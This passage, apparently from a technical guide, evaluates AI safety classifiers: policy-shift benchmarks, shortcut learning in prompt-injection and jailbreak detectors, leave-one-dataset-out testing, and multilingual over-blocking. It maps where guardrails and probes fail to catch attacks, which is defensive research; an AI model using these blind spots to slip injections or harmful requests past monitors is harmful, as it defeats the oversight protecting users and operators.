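A detector that ignores the policy gives the same verdict on both members of a pair, so it gets exactly one right. Its accuracy is 50% and its pair score is 0%. A detector that guesses at random also has an accuracy of 50%, but its expected pair score is 25%. A pair score near zero is therefore a sign that the detector reacts to the content and hardly at all to the rules.

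### What the paired tests found

Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) built such a test for images, PolicyShiftBench, in *PolicyShiftGuard*. It has 2,000 test cases but only 265 images, and all but three of the images should be blocked in some cases and allowed in others. Each case supplies seven rules, one for each category of risk, and the detector should block any image that breaks at least one of them. For example, a rule for medical education permits nudity in a medical context, while a rule for a family service forbids it everywhere.

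The researchers had three AI models record facts about each image, such as whether it showed a real weapon or a medical setting, and settled disagreements by majority vote. They then applied fixed rules to these facts to determine the correct verdict under each policy. Their Policy Shift Score takes every pair of cases that share an image and a risk category but have opposite correct verdicts, and counts a pair as correct only if the detector judges both cases correctly.

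| Detector | Accuracy (%) | F1 (%) | Policy Shift Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4, 12B | 51.4 | 19.6 | 1.6 |
| GuardReasoner-VL, 3B | 52.2 | 59.2 | 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7B | 52.6 | 20.6 | 4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 72B | 62.1 | 49.4 | 27.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.8 | 57.8 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 74.2 | 70.6 | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard, 7B | 78.1 | 76.9 | 72.1 |

The specialised guardrails Llama Guard 4 and GuardReasoner-VL behave much like a detector that ignores the policy, though GuardReasoner-VL's F1 score of 59% would look tolerable in an ordinary evaluation. The larger Qwen model does better than the smaller one but barely exceeds the 25% expected from random guessing. GPT-5.4 and Gemini clearly respond to the rules but get only about half of the pairs right, and models released since may do better. People who took the test without seeing the answers were 88% to 90% accurate,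 which suggests that some cases are hard or wrongly labelled.

PolicyShiftGuard is the researchers' own model, and half of the test uses the same families of policies as its training. On the other half, which uses 12 policies that were not in its training, its Policy Shift Score was 70%, against 56% for Gemini. But Gemini had higher ordinary accuracy on that half, at 78% against 70%. The two measures can rank the models differently because the Policy Shift Score gives every group of cases equal weight and leaves out groups without opposite verdicts.

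The test in *SingGuard* covers text as well as images. Its 2,000 examples are split equally into four groups by whether the content is safe under the default rules and whether it is safe under the rules supplied with it. Each example also comes with distractor rules that don't apply to it. The table gives accuracy in each group for SingGuard in its slow mode, which reasons before answering, and for two general-purpose models.

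| Default verdict, then correct verdict | Qwen3-VL-8B (%) | Qwen3-32B-Thinking (%) | SingGuard, slow (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, then unsafe | 52.4 | 64.8 | 75.8 |
| Safe, then safe | 94.4 | 93.2 | 91.6 |
| Unsafe, then safe | 73.8 | 73.6 | 72.2 |
| Safe, then unsafe | 38.0 | 51.8 | 57.0 |
| Average | 64.7 | 70.9 | 74.2 |

All three models did worst on new prohibitions. Qwen3-VL-8B let through 62% of the content that only a new rule forbade, and even SingGuard let through 43%. SingGuard also blocked 28% of the content that the new rules permit, slightly worse than the other two models. The pharmacy's paracetamol question is this kind of permitted content.

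SingGuard flags more content overall, which may explain part of its gain but isn't the main reason for it. Averaged across the groups, its true-positive rate is 66%, compared with 45% for Qwen3-VL-8B, while its false-positive rate is 18%, compared with 16%. Its advantage in average accuracy shrinks to about three points against the larger Qwen model, and SingGuard's own developers wrote the test. The test also scores each group separately, so it doesn't measure how often a model gets both verdicts right on the same content.

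In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) took content that broke a rule and deleted only that rule from the policy, so that the correct verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, correctly changed its verdict in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a detector trained specifically to follow supplied policies, did so in only 36%.

DynaGuard's verdict seems to depend on having a list of rules, but often not on whether the list includes the relevant rule. When the researchers deleted the entire list, DynaGuard and the two Qwen models mostly returned "safe", and their F1 scores fell below 6%. Running a detector with and without its policy would therefore be too weak a test of whether it follows the policy. Qwen3-4B isn't a good detector either, since its F1 score with the full list was only 27%.

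### Training on opposite verdicts

If a detector learned to ignore the policy because its training examples never required reading it, the remedy is to add examples that do. Bai and colleagues create these by taking a piece of content and editing a rule that applies to it. They widen or narrow the rule's scope, add an exemption, or change what counts as evidence or intent, then recompute the label under the edited rule. The same message can then appear in training both as a violation and as permitted, so the detector has to read the rule to label it correctly.

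They also vary the policy's form, giving the model full lists, single rules, summaries and rewritten versions with new titles, so that it can't rely on a category's position or name. A language model proposes some of the new rules, and other models check them. The team discards or revises any example whose label doesn't fit its rule.

Song and colleagues add a penalty that applies directly to pairs. In the notation used earlier, with x for the image, d for the detector and p for the policy, the penalty is

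max(0, m − [s(x; d, p_block) − s(x; d, p_allow)])

where m is the smallest acceptable gap between the two scores. Take m as 0.5 and apply the formula to the paracetamol question. If Detector A scores it 0.88 under both versions, the gap is 0 and the penalty is 0.5. If Detector C scores it 0.88 and 0.12, the gap is 0.76 and the penalty is 0. A detector that looks only at the content always pays the full penalty.

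The penalty term made a large difference. PolicyShiftGuard's 7-billion-parameter model had an average F1 score of 73% after a first stage of training on varied policies, and a second stage, on pairs, raised it to 77%. Without the penalty, the second stage lowered the score from 73% to 59% on the same material.

How well the models follow a policy still depends partly on how similar it is to the ones they were trained on. The smaller, 3-billion-parameter version was 87% accurate on familiar families of policies and 61% accurate on new ones. The policies were also mostly in English and written in one structured style. Song and colleagues did not test long legal documents or rules that users write for themselves.

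### Written rules or past decisions: the Bluesky study

Real platform policies are much longer than the rules in these tests. Majumdar and colleagues counted about 3,000 words in Bluesky's policy and 26,000 in Meta's. They tested whether general-purpose models can apply Bluesky's policy to 4,000 real posts. Two of the researchers labelled the posts by hand, and a third settled disagreements. Bluesky doesn't publish the detailed rules that its human moderators use, so the researchers instead used those of Hive, a company whose software automates some of Bluesky's labels.

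On 1,000 random posts, Gemini 3.5 with the full written policy had an F1 score of 0.60. Bluesky's own moderation scored 0.22, because it found only about one violation in eight. Most models did better with the detailed rules than with a short description of each label, mainly because they flagged fewer harmless posts.

The researchers also replaced the detailed rules with examples of past decisions, using ten typical posts for each label and ten safe ones. Gemini then scored 0.59. The sample contained only about 27 violating posts, so the difference between 0.59 and 0.60 isn't meaningful. Examples with images made the open-weight model Gemma 4 about 6.5 times slower, while the bill was 2.7 times as high for Gemini and 32 times as high for GPT-5.6.

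The study also compared two specialised detectors with the general-purpose models they came from. Meta built Llama Guard 4 around its own categories, while Mistral designed Shieldstral to accept different policies. The results below are for the random posts.

| Detector | Policy supplied | Posts flagged (%) | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | its own | 11.5 | 0.09 | 0.42 | 0.14 |
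| Llama Guard 4 | Bluesky's | 7.5 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Llama 4 | Bluesky's | 6.7 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| Shieldstral | Bluesky's | 34.2 | 0.07 | 0.96 | 0.13 |
| Mistral | Bluesky's | 9.7 | 0.22 | 0.88 | 0.35 |

Bluesky's policy improved Llama Guard's verdicts. On another 1,000 posts, all harmless and from verified organisations, the share it flagged fell from 15% to 4%. It still performed much worse than Llama 4, which received the same text. A detector that accepts any policy can still apply Bluesky's badly, as Shieldstral did when it flagged a third of all random posts.

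Some of Llama Guard's errors may come from the unfamiliar form of social media posts rather than the unfamiliar policy, because its developers trained it on conversations with chatbots. The experiment can't separate the two causes. Majumdar and colleagues also note that they didn't test what happens when a platform revises its rules. The paired tests are better evidence on that question, although their content is less realistic.

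### Order, wording and length

Even a classifier that relies on the right rule may apply it differently when the rules are reordered. Li and colleagues gave models the same rules in three different orders, which should not affect the verdict. DynaGuard-8B's verdicts were consistent in 87% of cases, and its accuracy fell from 82% to 74%. Qwen3-4B's verdicts were consistent in 80% of cases, or 89% when it reasoned first, and GuardReasoner-3B's in 66%.

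These effects are large compared with that of a typical revision. In the previous section's example, the old and new policies disagreed on 0.2% of requests. If moving a paragraph changed even 1% of verdicts, it would have five times the effect of the revision. Live traffic has more easy cases than a benchmark, so the share of verdicts that change is probably lower than these tests suggest, but a team should measure it before a release by running the old policy in two different orders and counting the verdicts that change. If switching to the new policy changes no more verdicts than reordering the old one, the count doesn't show that the detector is applying the revision.

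Lu and colleagues cite earlier research which found that language models' judgments depend on formatting, input length and the position of the relevant information. They add that a model may judge the same post differently when given the same prompt twice. The LPG experiments tested this over 15 runs with varying degrees of randomness. On 100 difficult examples, the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Thinking had a standard deviation of 2.7 points, compared with 0.3 points for LPG, because LPG generates only a short verdict.

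A model may also not use all of a long policy. Majumdar and colleagues asked two models to cite the parts of Bluesky's policy that supported their verdicts on posts that Bluesky had labelled. About 40% of the 177 rules never appeared in either model's answers. Some of these rules may not have applied to any of the posts, and a model's citations are an imperfect guide to what influenced it. The models tended to cite the same rules when they agreed on a label and different ones when they disagreed. For example, Gemma 4 labelled some posts as rude, citing the definition, while Qwen3.5 called them safe and cited the exceptions.

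Neumann and colleagues use such weaknesses to argue against "policy-as-prompt" moderation, in which an organisation gives its rules to a general-purpose model and lets it judge. They observe that the model may not follow these rules, because its developer has usually given it other instructions that take priority. They also object that people start to write the rules for the machine, and that communities lose expertise when their members no longer apply their own rules. Their paper reports no experiments. The measurements above are consistent with its claim that a prompt alone can't guarantee behaviour, but they also show that some models follow supplied rules much better than others. The objections about expertise and accountability would apply even if a model followed every rule.

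### Reasoning through the rules

One response to these problems is to make the detector check content against the policy in fixed steps. SingGuard's slow mode describes the content and marks each rule as violated, not violated or not applicable before giving its verdict. LPG identifies the user's intent, selects the relevant rules, and then names the ones that the content violates. If the pharmacy's detector blocked the paracetamol question and cited the general ban on dose advice, a reviewer would see at once that it had missed the exemption.

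Reasoning improves SingGuard's result on the test with changing rules by about two points, but it raises the time per item from 0.4 seconds in fast mode to 7.3 seconds in slow mode. A hybrid mode, which reasons only when confidence in the first answer is low, takes 0.7 seconds and keeps most of the gain. AdaGuard decides separately for each policy whether to reason. LPG compresses the reasoning into ten steps of internal computation that produce no text, so it averages 0.7 seconds, compared with 8.4 for Qwen3-4B-Thinking. However, a reviewer can read only LPG's verdict and the rule numbers, not the reasoning that led to them.

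Li and colleagues shuffled many of the rule lists in a benchmark of difficult policies and removed the violated rules from some of them. LPG's accuracy was 72% on the altered benchmark, compared with 74% on the original, while DynaGuard-4B's fell from 72% to 59%. Both models had trained on the benchmark's training data, but LPG's developers had also varied the lists during training, so its reasoning doesn't fully explain its smaller drop.

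More reasoning doesn't always help. In AdaGuard's evaluation, a model that appears to be gpt-oss-safeguard had an F1 score of 87% on new policies at its lowest reasoning setting and 78% at its highest, which took over a minute per example. Song and colleagues found that training PolicyShiftGuard to reason before answering lowered its average F1 score from 77% to 65%. Reasoning seems to help general-purpose models not specifically trained on changing rules, but a team using a detector with such training would have to test whether it helps.

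### Editing cases instead of rules

CaseLaw, which Lu and colleagues built at Xiaohongshu, avoids the problem of wording because no model reads the policy when the system judges a post. One model, trained on 100,000 annotated posts, extracts a post's main claim and topic and quotes several suspicious passages. A second model turns this summary into a list of numbers, which the system uses to find the 16 most similar posts in a library of 40,000 past cases. Each case has its own similarity threshold, and if the new post meets it, the case counts as one vote for its current label. The post gets the label with the most votes.

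When the policy changes, people edit the labels and thresholds in the library or add new cases, without changing either model. This is how CaseLaw kept nearly all of its precision and recall through the policy revision described in the previous section. A reviewer who doubts a verdict can also look up the cases that produced it.

Somebody still has to interpret the new policy and decide which of the 40,000 cases it affects. The library also can't capture a distinction that the summaries leave out. To add the paracetamol exemption, the pharmacy would relabel past questions about the printed dose and leave questions about doubling it as they were. If the first model summarised both as "asks about a child's dose of paracetamol", they would be almost identical in the library, and no choice of labels would reliably separate them. CaseLaw keeps passages from the original post partly for this reason.

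A rule about something new poses a different problem, because the library has no cases of it yet. CaseLaw sends a post to a human reviewer when no past case is similar enough to vote, and the reviewer's decision can then become the first case. But if the post resembles old, harmless cases closely enough, their votes will allow it, so the team needs to add examples of the new violation before the rule takes effect.

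## Classifiers that learn where the data came from instead of what is harmful

A detector trained on correct, up-to-date labels can still learn the wrong pattern. Training reinforces any feature that predicts the labels, and the easiest one to learn may have nothing to do with the policy.

### When the source gives away the label

The pharmacy collects 4,000 texts to train a new classifier. The permitted examples are 2,000 emails from its own archive. The violating examples are 2,000 prompts from a public collection in which people ask a chatbot to play a doctor and prescribe something. Every email has a subject line and none of the prompts do, so a classifier can label all 4,000 texts correctly by checking only for a subject line.

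Researchers call this shortcut learning. A model relies on a feature that predicts the label in its training data but has no real connection to that label. Once in use, the pharmacy's classifier would pass an email in which a customer asks whether to double his dose of heart tablets. It would also block a chat message about opening hours because the message has no subject line.

The usual test wouldn't reveal the problem. The team trains on a random 80% of the texts and measures accuracy on the other 800. About half of those are emails from the same archive and the rest are prompts from the same collection, so the subject line predicts their labels just as well, and the classifier scores 100%. Five-fold cross-validation, which repeats the procedure with a different fifth set aside each time, would give the same result. Testing on a random split can show that a model has memorised individual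 texts, but not that it relies on a pattern found throughout the dataset.

In public safety data, a sample's source often predicts its label. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, assembled 18 datasets with about 105,000 samples, 47% of them malicious. The malicious samples include harmful requests, jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round a model's safety training) and prompt injections (text that tries to make a model follow an outsider's instructions). After he merged two very similar datasets, six of the remaining 17 contained only malicious samples and five contained only benign ones. Based on the sizes and proportions he lists, a program that recognised each sample's dataset and answered with that dataset's more common label would be right about 90% of the time, without judging the sample's content.

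### Leave-one-dataset-out evaluation

A stricter test holds out a whole dataset at a time. For datasets D₁ to D_K, the result for dataset i is

LODOᵢ = M(f₋ᵢ, Dᵢ)

where f₋ᵢ is a classifier trained on every dataset except Dᵢ, and M is a measure such as accuracy. The team trains K classifiers, tests each on the one dataset it has never seen, and reports the K results. It can also pool all the held-out predictions into one overall figure. The pharmacy couldn't do this with its two collections, because leaving out the emails would leave only violating texts to train on. The procedure needs several sources for each class.

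Researchers in other fields already used this method under the name leave-one-domain-out. Fomin applied it to detectors of malicious prompts. His detectors were activation probes that read a language model's internal state at the end of the user's message. They used logistic regression, which multiplies each input number by a weight and turns the sum into a score between 0 and 1. The table shows their AUROC.

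| Model that the probe read | Cross-validation | Whole datasets held out | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen 3.5, 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen 3.5, 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

For Llama, the share of malicious-benign pairs that the probe ranked wrongly rose 22-fold, from 0.4% to 8.8%. Some of this increase may come from pooling the held-out scores of 17 different classifiers, since a 0.6 from one need not mean the same as a 0.6 from another. Measuring accuracy on each dataset separately avoids this problem, although the result depends on the threshold, which was 0.5. For six datasets with official test sets, Fomin could compare a Llama probe that had been trained on the same source with one that hadn't.

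| Dataset | Contents | Same source in training (%) | Source held out (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | Half malicious, half benign | 94.5 | 69.1 | 25.4 |
| mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 99.5 | 79.4 | 20.1 |
| qualifire | 40% malicious | 95.8 | 77.8 | 18.0 |
| enron | Benign company emails | 99.2 | 82.6 | 16.6 |
| deepset | 37% malicious | 80.2 | 77.7 | 2.5 |
| safeguard | 30% malicious | 97.9 | 96.7 | 1.2 |

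The two accuracy columns use different samples from each dataset, so the smallest gaps mean little. The average gap was 12.5 points across five datasets that contain both classes, so single-label datasets alone don't explain the large gaps.

The Enron emails come closest to the pharmacy's problem. They are all benign, so every error on them is a false alarm, and leaving them out of training raised the false-positive rate from 0.8% to 17.4%. Two other datasets in the benchmark contain emails, nearly all of which include malicious instructions. Without Enron, most of the emails in the training data were attacks. Fomin didn't test whether this caused the false alarms, but they are what one would expect from a probe that had partly learned to recognise emails.

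A probe's accuracy on one new dataset is a poor guide to its accuracy on another. The Llama probe detected 91% of the harmful requests in AdvBench when that dataset was new to it, but only 43% of those in HarmBench. On InjecAgent, a set of prompt injections hidden in the output of software tools, the Llama probe detected 99% and the probe on the smaller Qwen model detected none.

### What the probes had learned

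Fomin trained another classifier to identify, from the internal states, which of 18 datasets each sample came from. It was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for random guessing. A detector could therefore use a text's source, but this result doesn't show that it does.

He therefore looked at the detector's weights. He first passed Llama's internal states through a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites them as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Each number, called a feature, should ideally correspond to one recognisable concept. He then trained the detector on these features and measured how much of each feature's weight survived when he left out a dataset. If w is a feature's weight with all the data and w₋ᵢ is its weight without dataset i, its retention is

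r = the smallest value of w₋ᵢ / w over all datasets i

In an imaginary example, dataset A contains office emails, all permitted; dataset B contains role-play prompts, all violating; and dataset C contains customers' questions, some permitted and some violating. A positive weight makes the classifier more likely to label a text "violating".

| Feature | Weight with all data | Without A | Without B | Without C | Retention |
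|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for a dose | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.80 |
| Opens with "Imagine you are" | 2.5 | 2.4 | 0.2 | 2.6 | 0.08 |
| Has a subject line | −1.5 | 0.3 | −1.4 | −1.6 | −0.20 |

The request for a dose keeps at least 80% of its weight whichever dataset is left out. The role-play opening loses nearly all of its weight without dataset B, and the subject line changes from a sign of permitted content to a weak sign of a violation without dataset A. Fomin classes a feature as a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5, so the role-play opening and the subject line would both count.

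By this standard, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights in the Llama detector (28%) were shortcuts, as were 22 of 50 (44%) in the Gemma detector. These shares depend heavily on the cut-off of 0.5. For Llama, the share is 14% at a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% at 0.7. Six of the 14 Llama shortcuts were active at least one and a half times as often on malicious samples as on benign ones, so someone who only compared the two classes would have mistaken them for useful signals.

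Low retention shows that a feature depends on one dataset, which isn't always a fault. If B were the only dataset with questions about poisons, the feature "mentions a poison" would lose its weight without B, even though it is relevant to the policy. When Fomin deleted all 14 shortcuts, the average AUROC on datasets with both classes changed by only 0.1 points because other features made up for the loss, so he doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

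Another of his experiments suggests why the gap is hard to close. He found the 16 directions in Llama's original internal states that best distinguish the datasets and removed them before training. If those directions carried only information about the source, the detector should have done better on new datasets. Instead, it did 1.75 points worse overall, while removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. The information about where a text came from seems to overlap with the information about whether it is harmful, so removing one damages the other. The effect varied widely between datasets, with the result on one set of malicious emails improving by 21 points and the result on InjecAgent falling by 34.

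Fomin tried seven standard remedies in all, six on Llama and one on Gemma.

| Remedy | Change in overall held-out result (points) |
|---|---|
| Train the model to hide the dataset's identity | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions | −1.75 |
| Weight samples by the inverse of dataset size | −1.0 |
| Weight samples by the inverse square root of dataset size | −0.5 |
| Balance the categories of attack | −0.8 |
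| Balance malicious and benign samples within datasets | 0.0 |
| Delete the 22 shortcut features (Gemma) | +0.7 |

None of these comes near to closing the 8-point gap, although the comparison is rough because the changes appear to be in accuracy and the gap is in AUROC. Fomin also didn't search every setting of each method, and the first remedy's results varied from run to run. Still, it makes sense that reweighting failed, because counting the existing samples differently doesn't add harmless emails to training data that has almost none.

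Collecting the data differently looks more promising. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) describes a detector trained only on Enron emails, half of which had an attack inserted, so the detector could not use the email format to predict the label. On other collections, including Wikipedia pages, its AUROC was at least 0.9996 when every document was cut to 100 words. This test was easier than Fomin's, because the same researchers inserted the attacks in every collection.

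### Probes against production detectors

A detector that does badly on new datasets may still be better than the alternatives. Fomin compared his Llama probe with Meta's Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3, and with a Llama model prompted to act as a judge. For each comparison, he set the probe's threshold so that its false-positive rate on benign datasets matched the competitor's. The table shows the percentage of attacks each detector caught. Indirect injection means malicious instructions inside material the model has to process, such as an email.

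| False-positive rate | Detector | Harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Indirect injection | Password extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | Prompt Guard 2 | 36.7 | 48.5 | 37.3 | 100.0 |
| 0.4% | Probe | 45.8 | 20.4 | 20.5 | 11.5 |
| 3.0% | Llama Guard 3 | 97.4 | 28.9 | 27.4 | 15.2 |
| 3.0% | Probe | 63.9 | 55.6 | 60.4 | 54.1 |
| 4.4% | Prompted Llama | 85.8 | 60.0 | 7.1 | 31.8 |
| 4.4% | Probe | 67.0 | 62.7 | 64.9 | 63.4 |

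The probe leads on indirect injection at false-positive rates of 3.0% and 4.4%, but at 0.4% Prompt Guard caught nearly twice as many of these attacks as the probe did. The claim in Fomin's summary that the probe leads all three systems it was compared with therefore holds only if users accept more false alarms than Prompt Guard produces.

The competitors also had different purposes and training data. Llama Guard was trained on harmful conversations, and there it beats the probe by more than 30 points. The commercial models, unlike the probe, may have been tested on material they had already seen, because none of these datasets was held out of their training. The comparison is better evidence that each detector has its own blind spots than that any one detector is best.

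### The same fall in other tests

Other researchers have found similar or larger drops. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports that probes for malicious inputs were more than 98% accurate on familiar data but lost 15 to 99 points on unfamiliar data. Some fell to near zero, far below guessing, as would happen if a shortcut pointed to the wrong label. An early version of *GuardNet* (2026), a detector made of several small networks, did well on data from its own sources but scored an F1 of 0.46 on a dataset that its developers had held out.

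A public example comes from the 2026 edition of PAN, a long-running series of text-analysis contests, which asked teams to decide whether an AI model's written reasoning in reply to a query was safe. In *Writerslogic at PAN 2026*, Condrey (2026) fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual language model, for the task. The model's macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the safe and unsafe classes, was 0.834 on the validation data but 0.448 on the test data. Random guessing would score about 0.5 if the two classes were equally common.

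The organisers deliberately made the test data different from the training data. The training texts averaged 40 to 56 reasoning steps and were in one language, while the test texts averaged five steps and were in more than 15 languages. A classifier could therefore fail because it had learned patterns specific to the training texts or because it couldn't process the new ones, and the scores don't distinguish between these causes.

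The contest's other task, telling AI-written solutions from human ones, has a clearer example of a shortcut. One of Condrey's features detected the heading "Final Answer", which the model DeepSeek-R1 tends to print. The heading occurred at a rate of 93.6% in the training data and never in the test data. A classifier with such features fell from a macro-F1 of 0.97 to 0.69.

Condrey's figures don't support his claims that validation on familiar data selects the models that will fail and that validation and test scores on the safety task are inversely related.

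| Safety classifier | Validation macro-F1 | Test macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| XLM-RoBERTa | 0.834 | 0.448 |
| Word statistics with logistic regression | 0.793 | 0.500 |
| Rule that looks for refusals | 0.624 | 0.350 |
| Decision trees on 28 features | 0.502 | 0.362 |

Validation scores were a poor guide to the classifiers' test scores but a fair guide to their ranking. XLM-RoBERTa ranked first of the four in validation and second in the test, and the two weaker models stayed weaker. The task was at least partly solvable. Condrey's final system, which used a large language model to judge whether the query was harmful and checked separately for a refusal, among other signals, scored 0.66. PAN's *Reasoning Trajectory Detection 2026* (2026) reports that the best of the seven systems scored 0.75.

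Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, tested whether the ranking of the detectors also holds on new data. They trained on 694 prompts from three public sources, set each threshold on familiar data, and tested the detectors on three combinations of new sources. The first combined harmful requests with ordinary instructions. The second combined attacks with harmless prompts that contain words typical of attacks. The third was qualifire, a general set of injections that Fomin also used. The table gives macro-F1, averaged over three training samples.

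| Detector | Familiar sources | Harmful requests | Look-alikes | Qualifire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word statistics | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| Sentence meaning plus rules | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| RoBERTa | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| DeBERTa | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

A team that chose by the first column would deploy RoBERTa, a fine-tuned language model that does worst of the four detectors on look-alikes. The detector based on plain word statistics does worst on familiar sources and best on look-alikes. Akinrele and Gowda attribute its look-alike result to regularities in the wording of that test set, so the result is probably luck and not a reason to prefer the simple method.

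They also gave the word-based detector a hand-picked list of suspicious phrases. Its macro-F1 rose from 0.60 to 0.64 on familiar sources but fell from 0.81 to 0.62 on look-alikes. Evidently, a detector can acquire shortcuts from features people choose as well as from training. The familiar test set had only 149 prompts and the results varied between training samples, so small differences in the table are unreliable.

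Detectors already on the market show the same dependence on the data. ProtectAI's injection classifier, which Akinrele and Gowda used without retraining, scored 0.72 on qualifire and 0.45 on look-alikes. Fomin also tested it, along with a classifier from Deepset. ProtectAI's flagged 4% of benign samples and caught 8% of indirect injections. Deepset's caught nearly everything but flagged 82% of benign samples.

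Holding out only the attacks is a weaker test than also holding out the source of the benign prompts. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) reports that a detector called AdvGuard caught 99.98% of attacks from families absent from its training, with no false positives. However, the benign prompts used for training and testing came from a random split of one pool, so a classifier could have learned to recognise that pool and flag everything else. AdvGuard may well be as good as its score suggests, but showing this would require testing it on benign prompts from a new source.

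### Is holding out a whole dataset too harsh?

A deployed guardrail seldom faces an entirely new source suddenly. If the pharmacy trains a detector on questions from its website, nearly all of next week's questions will come from the same website. Splitting the website's questions into training and test sets at random, or better, by date, gives a fairer estimate of the detector's accuracy on that traffic than testing it on somebody else's dataset.

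The definition of "malicious" also varies between datasets. A request for help in obtaining a gun illegally is malicious in AdvBench, but a detector built only for prompt injection should let it pass. ProtectAI's classifier flagged none of the harmful requests in Fomin's benchmark, perhaps for this reason. Part of the gap he measured may therefore be concept shift, which better training on the other datasets wouldn't remove.

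This objection is fair as far as average accuracy goes, but a new source can do a lot of harm without moving the average much. Say the pharmacy opens an email channel that brings 5% of its permitted messages, and the detector's false-positive rates are those of the Enron test, 0.8% for familiar sources and 17.4% for the new one. The overall rate is

0.95 × 0.8% + 0.05 × 17.4% = 1.63%

which sounds tolerable. More than half of the false alarms, however, would fall on the 5% of messages that came by email.

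Holding out one public dataset may be too easy a test, because the remaining datasets can resemble it more closely than live traffic does. In Fomin's benchmark, 10.5% of the samples, all benign, had an exact duplicate in another dataset. Training on a similar dataset also helps the probe. It caught 71% of harmful requests when either AdvBench or HarmBench was held out alone, but only 45% when both were held out together. The other categories changed by only one to four points. Fomin acknowledges that the test is too easy if the datasets share their methods of construction, and may be too easy or too hard if they don't represent a system's real traffic.

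OpenAI encountered this difference between public and production data early on. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the company's moderation classifier and includes data selection among the conditions for its success. OpenAI used active learning, in which the system picks examples for people to label, to capture rare kinds of violation, and several methods to prevent overfitting.

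An organisation can apply the leave-one-out procedure to its own records. The pharmacy could treat its website, its emails and the tablets in its branches as separate sources, label a sample of permitted and violating messages from each, and hold out one source at a time. A random split of the same data would estimate how well the detector works on existing channels, and the held-out results would give some idea of how well it would work on a new one.

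## Inputs that differ from the training data in language, length, format or subject

When the pharmacy opens its Lisbon branch, a detector trained on short English messages has to classify questions in Portuguese. Its inputs also differ from its training data when customers paste in whole leaflets, when the assistant starts querying a database, and when nurses begin using the assistant.

### When both kinds of error rise, and when only one does

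Suppose a guardrail scores every question 0.2 higher in Portuguese than in English. At a threshold of 0.5, it then blocks more permitted questions and misses fewer violations in Portuguese. The order of the scores hasn't changed, so AUROC stays the same, and a separate threshold of 0.7 for Portuguese restores the English error rates. If the guardrail scored every question lower instead, it would miss more violations and block fewer permitted questions.

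The rates of misses and false alarms both rise if the detector becomes worse at telling violations from permitted questions. If it handles Portuguese poorly, some violations will score lower than they would in English and some permitted questions will score higher. Changing the threshold cannot then restore both old rates, because raising it can reduce only false alarms and lowering it can reduce only misses.

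A team can label a sample of the new inputs and measure the detector's false positive and false negative rates at the old threshold. If one rate is higher than on the original data and the other is lower, a separate threshold for the new inputs may be enough. If both are higher, the team needs new training data or a different detector.

### A new language

A detector based on word statistics has no weight for a Portuguese word that never appeared in its training data. A multilingual language model does better because it represents the English "tablet" and the Portuguese "comprimido" in similar ways. But the representations match only approximately, so the boundary it learned between violating and permitted text in English may be in the wrong place for Portuguese.

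*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from the company Astroware AI, describes a detector that, in early tests, missed translated harmful prompts much more often than English ones. The developers tried translating the harmful half of the training data. This made nearly all the Chinese text in training harmful, so the detector learned that a non-Latin script meant a violation and flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty.

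The developers then trained the model on harmful and permitted examples in each of 46 languages. They released two versions, with 0.8 billion and 4 billion parameters. The table shows the share of permitted prompts that each version flagged and the share of violating prompts that it missed.

| Languages | 0.8B: flagged (%) | 0.8B: missed (%) | 4B: flagged (%) | 4B: missed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
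| English | 22.1 | 0.3 | 16.1 | 0.3 |
| European and Semitic | 16.2 | 1.0 | 12.7 | 1.3 |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 22.5 | 1.4 | 17.6 | 1.9 |
| Arabic script | 22.9 | 2.0 | 17.8 | 2.6 |
| Indic | 68.5 | 5.8 | 60.7 | 9.3 |
| Southeast Asian | 62.7 | 8.7 | 52.6 | 12.0 |

On the test in the table, the smaller model's false-positive rate in English is 22.1%, and most other groups do about as well or better. The developers conclude that over-blocking rises in every other group because they compare against an English rate of 4.3%, which is an average over seven different benchmarks. Here, the choice of English test changes the false-positive rate more than switching from English to Chinese does.

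The Indic and Southeast Asian results are much worse, and a new threshold wouldn't fix them. If the developers raised the smaller model's threshold until it flagged only 22.1% of permitted Indic prompts, it would miss at least 5.8% of violations, compared with 0.3% in English.

The Indic and Southeast Asian rows probably describe only Hindi and Thai. The report presents the table as an internal evaluation, separate from the public test PolyGuardPrompts, but each model's average score is identical on both. Counting each of PolyGuardPrompts' 17 languages once also reproduces the table's averages, and Hindi and Thai are the only Indic and Southeast Asian languages among them.

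The cause of the over-blocking remains unknown. The developers attribute it to a shortage of harmful training examples, which made up 29% of the Indic data and 30% of the Southeast Asian data, compared with 45% of the English. Their own figures contradict this, because the share was even lower for the European group (27%) and for Chinese, Japanese and Korean (25%), which did far better. The amount of data doesn't explain it either, since the average Indic language had as many examples as the average European one.

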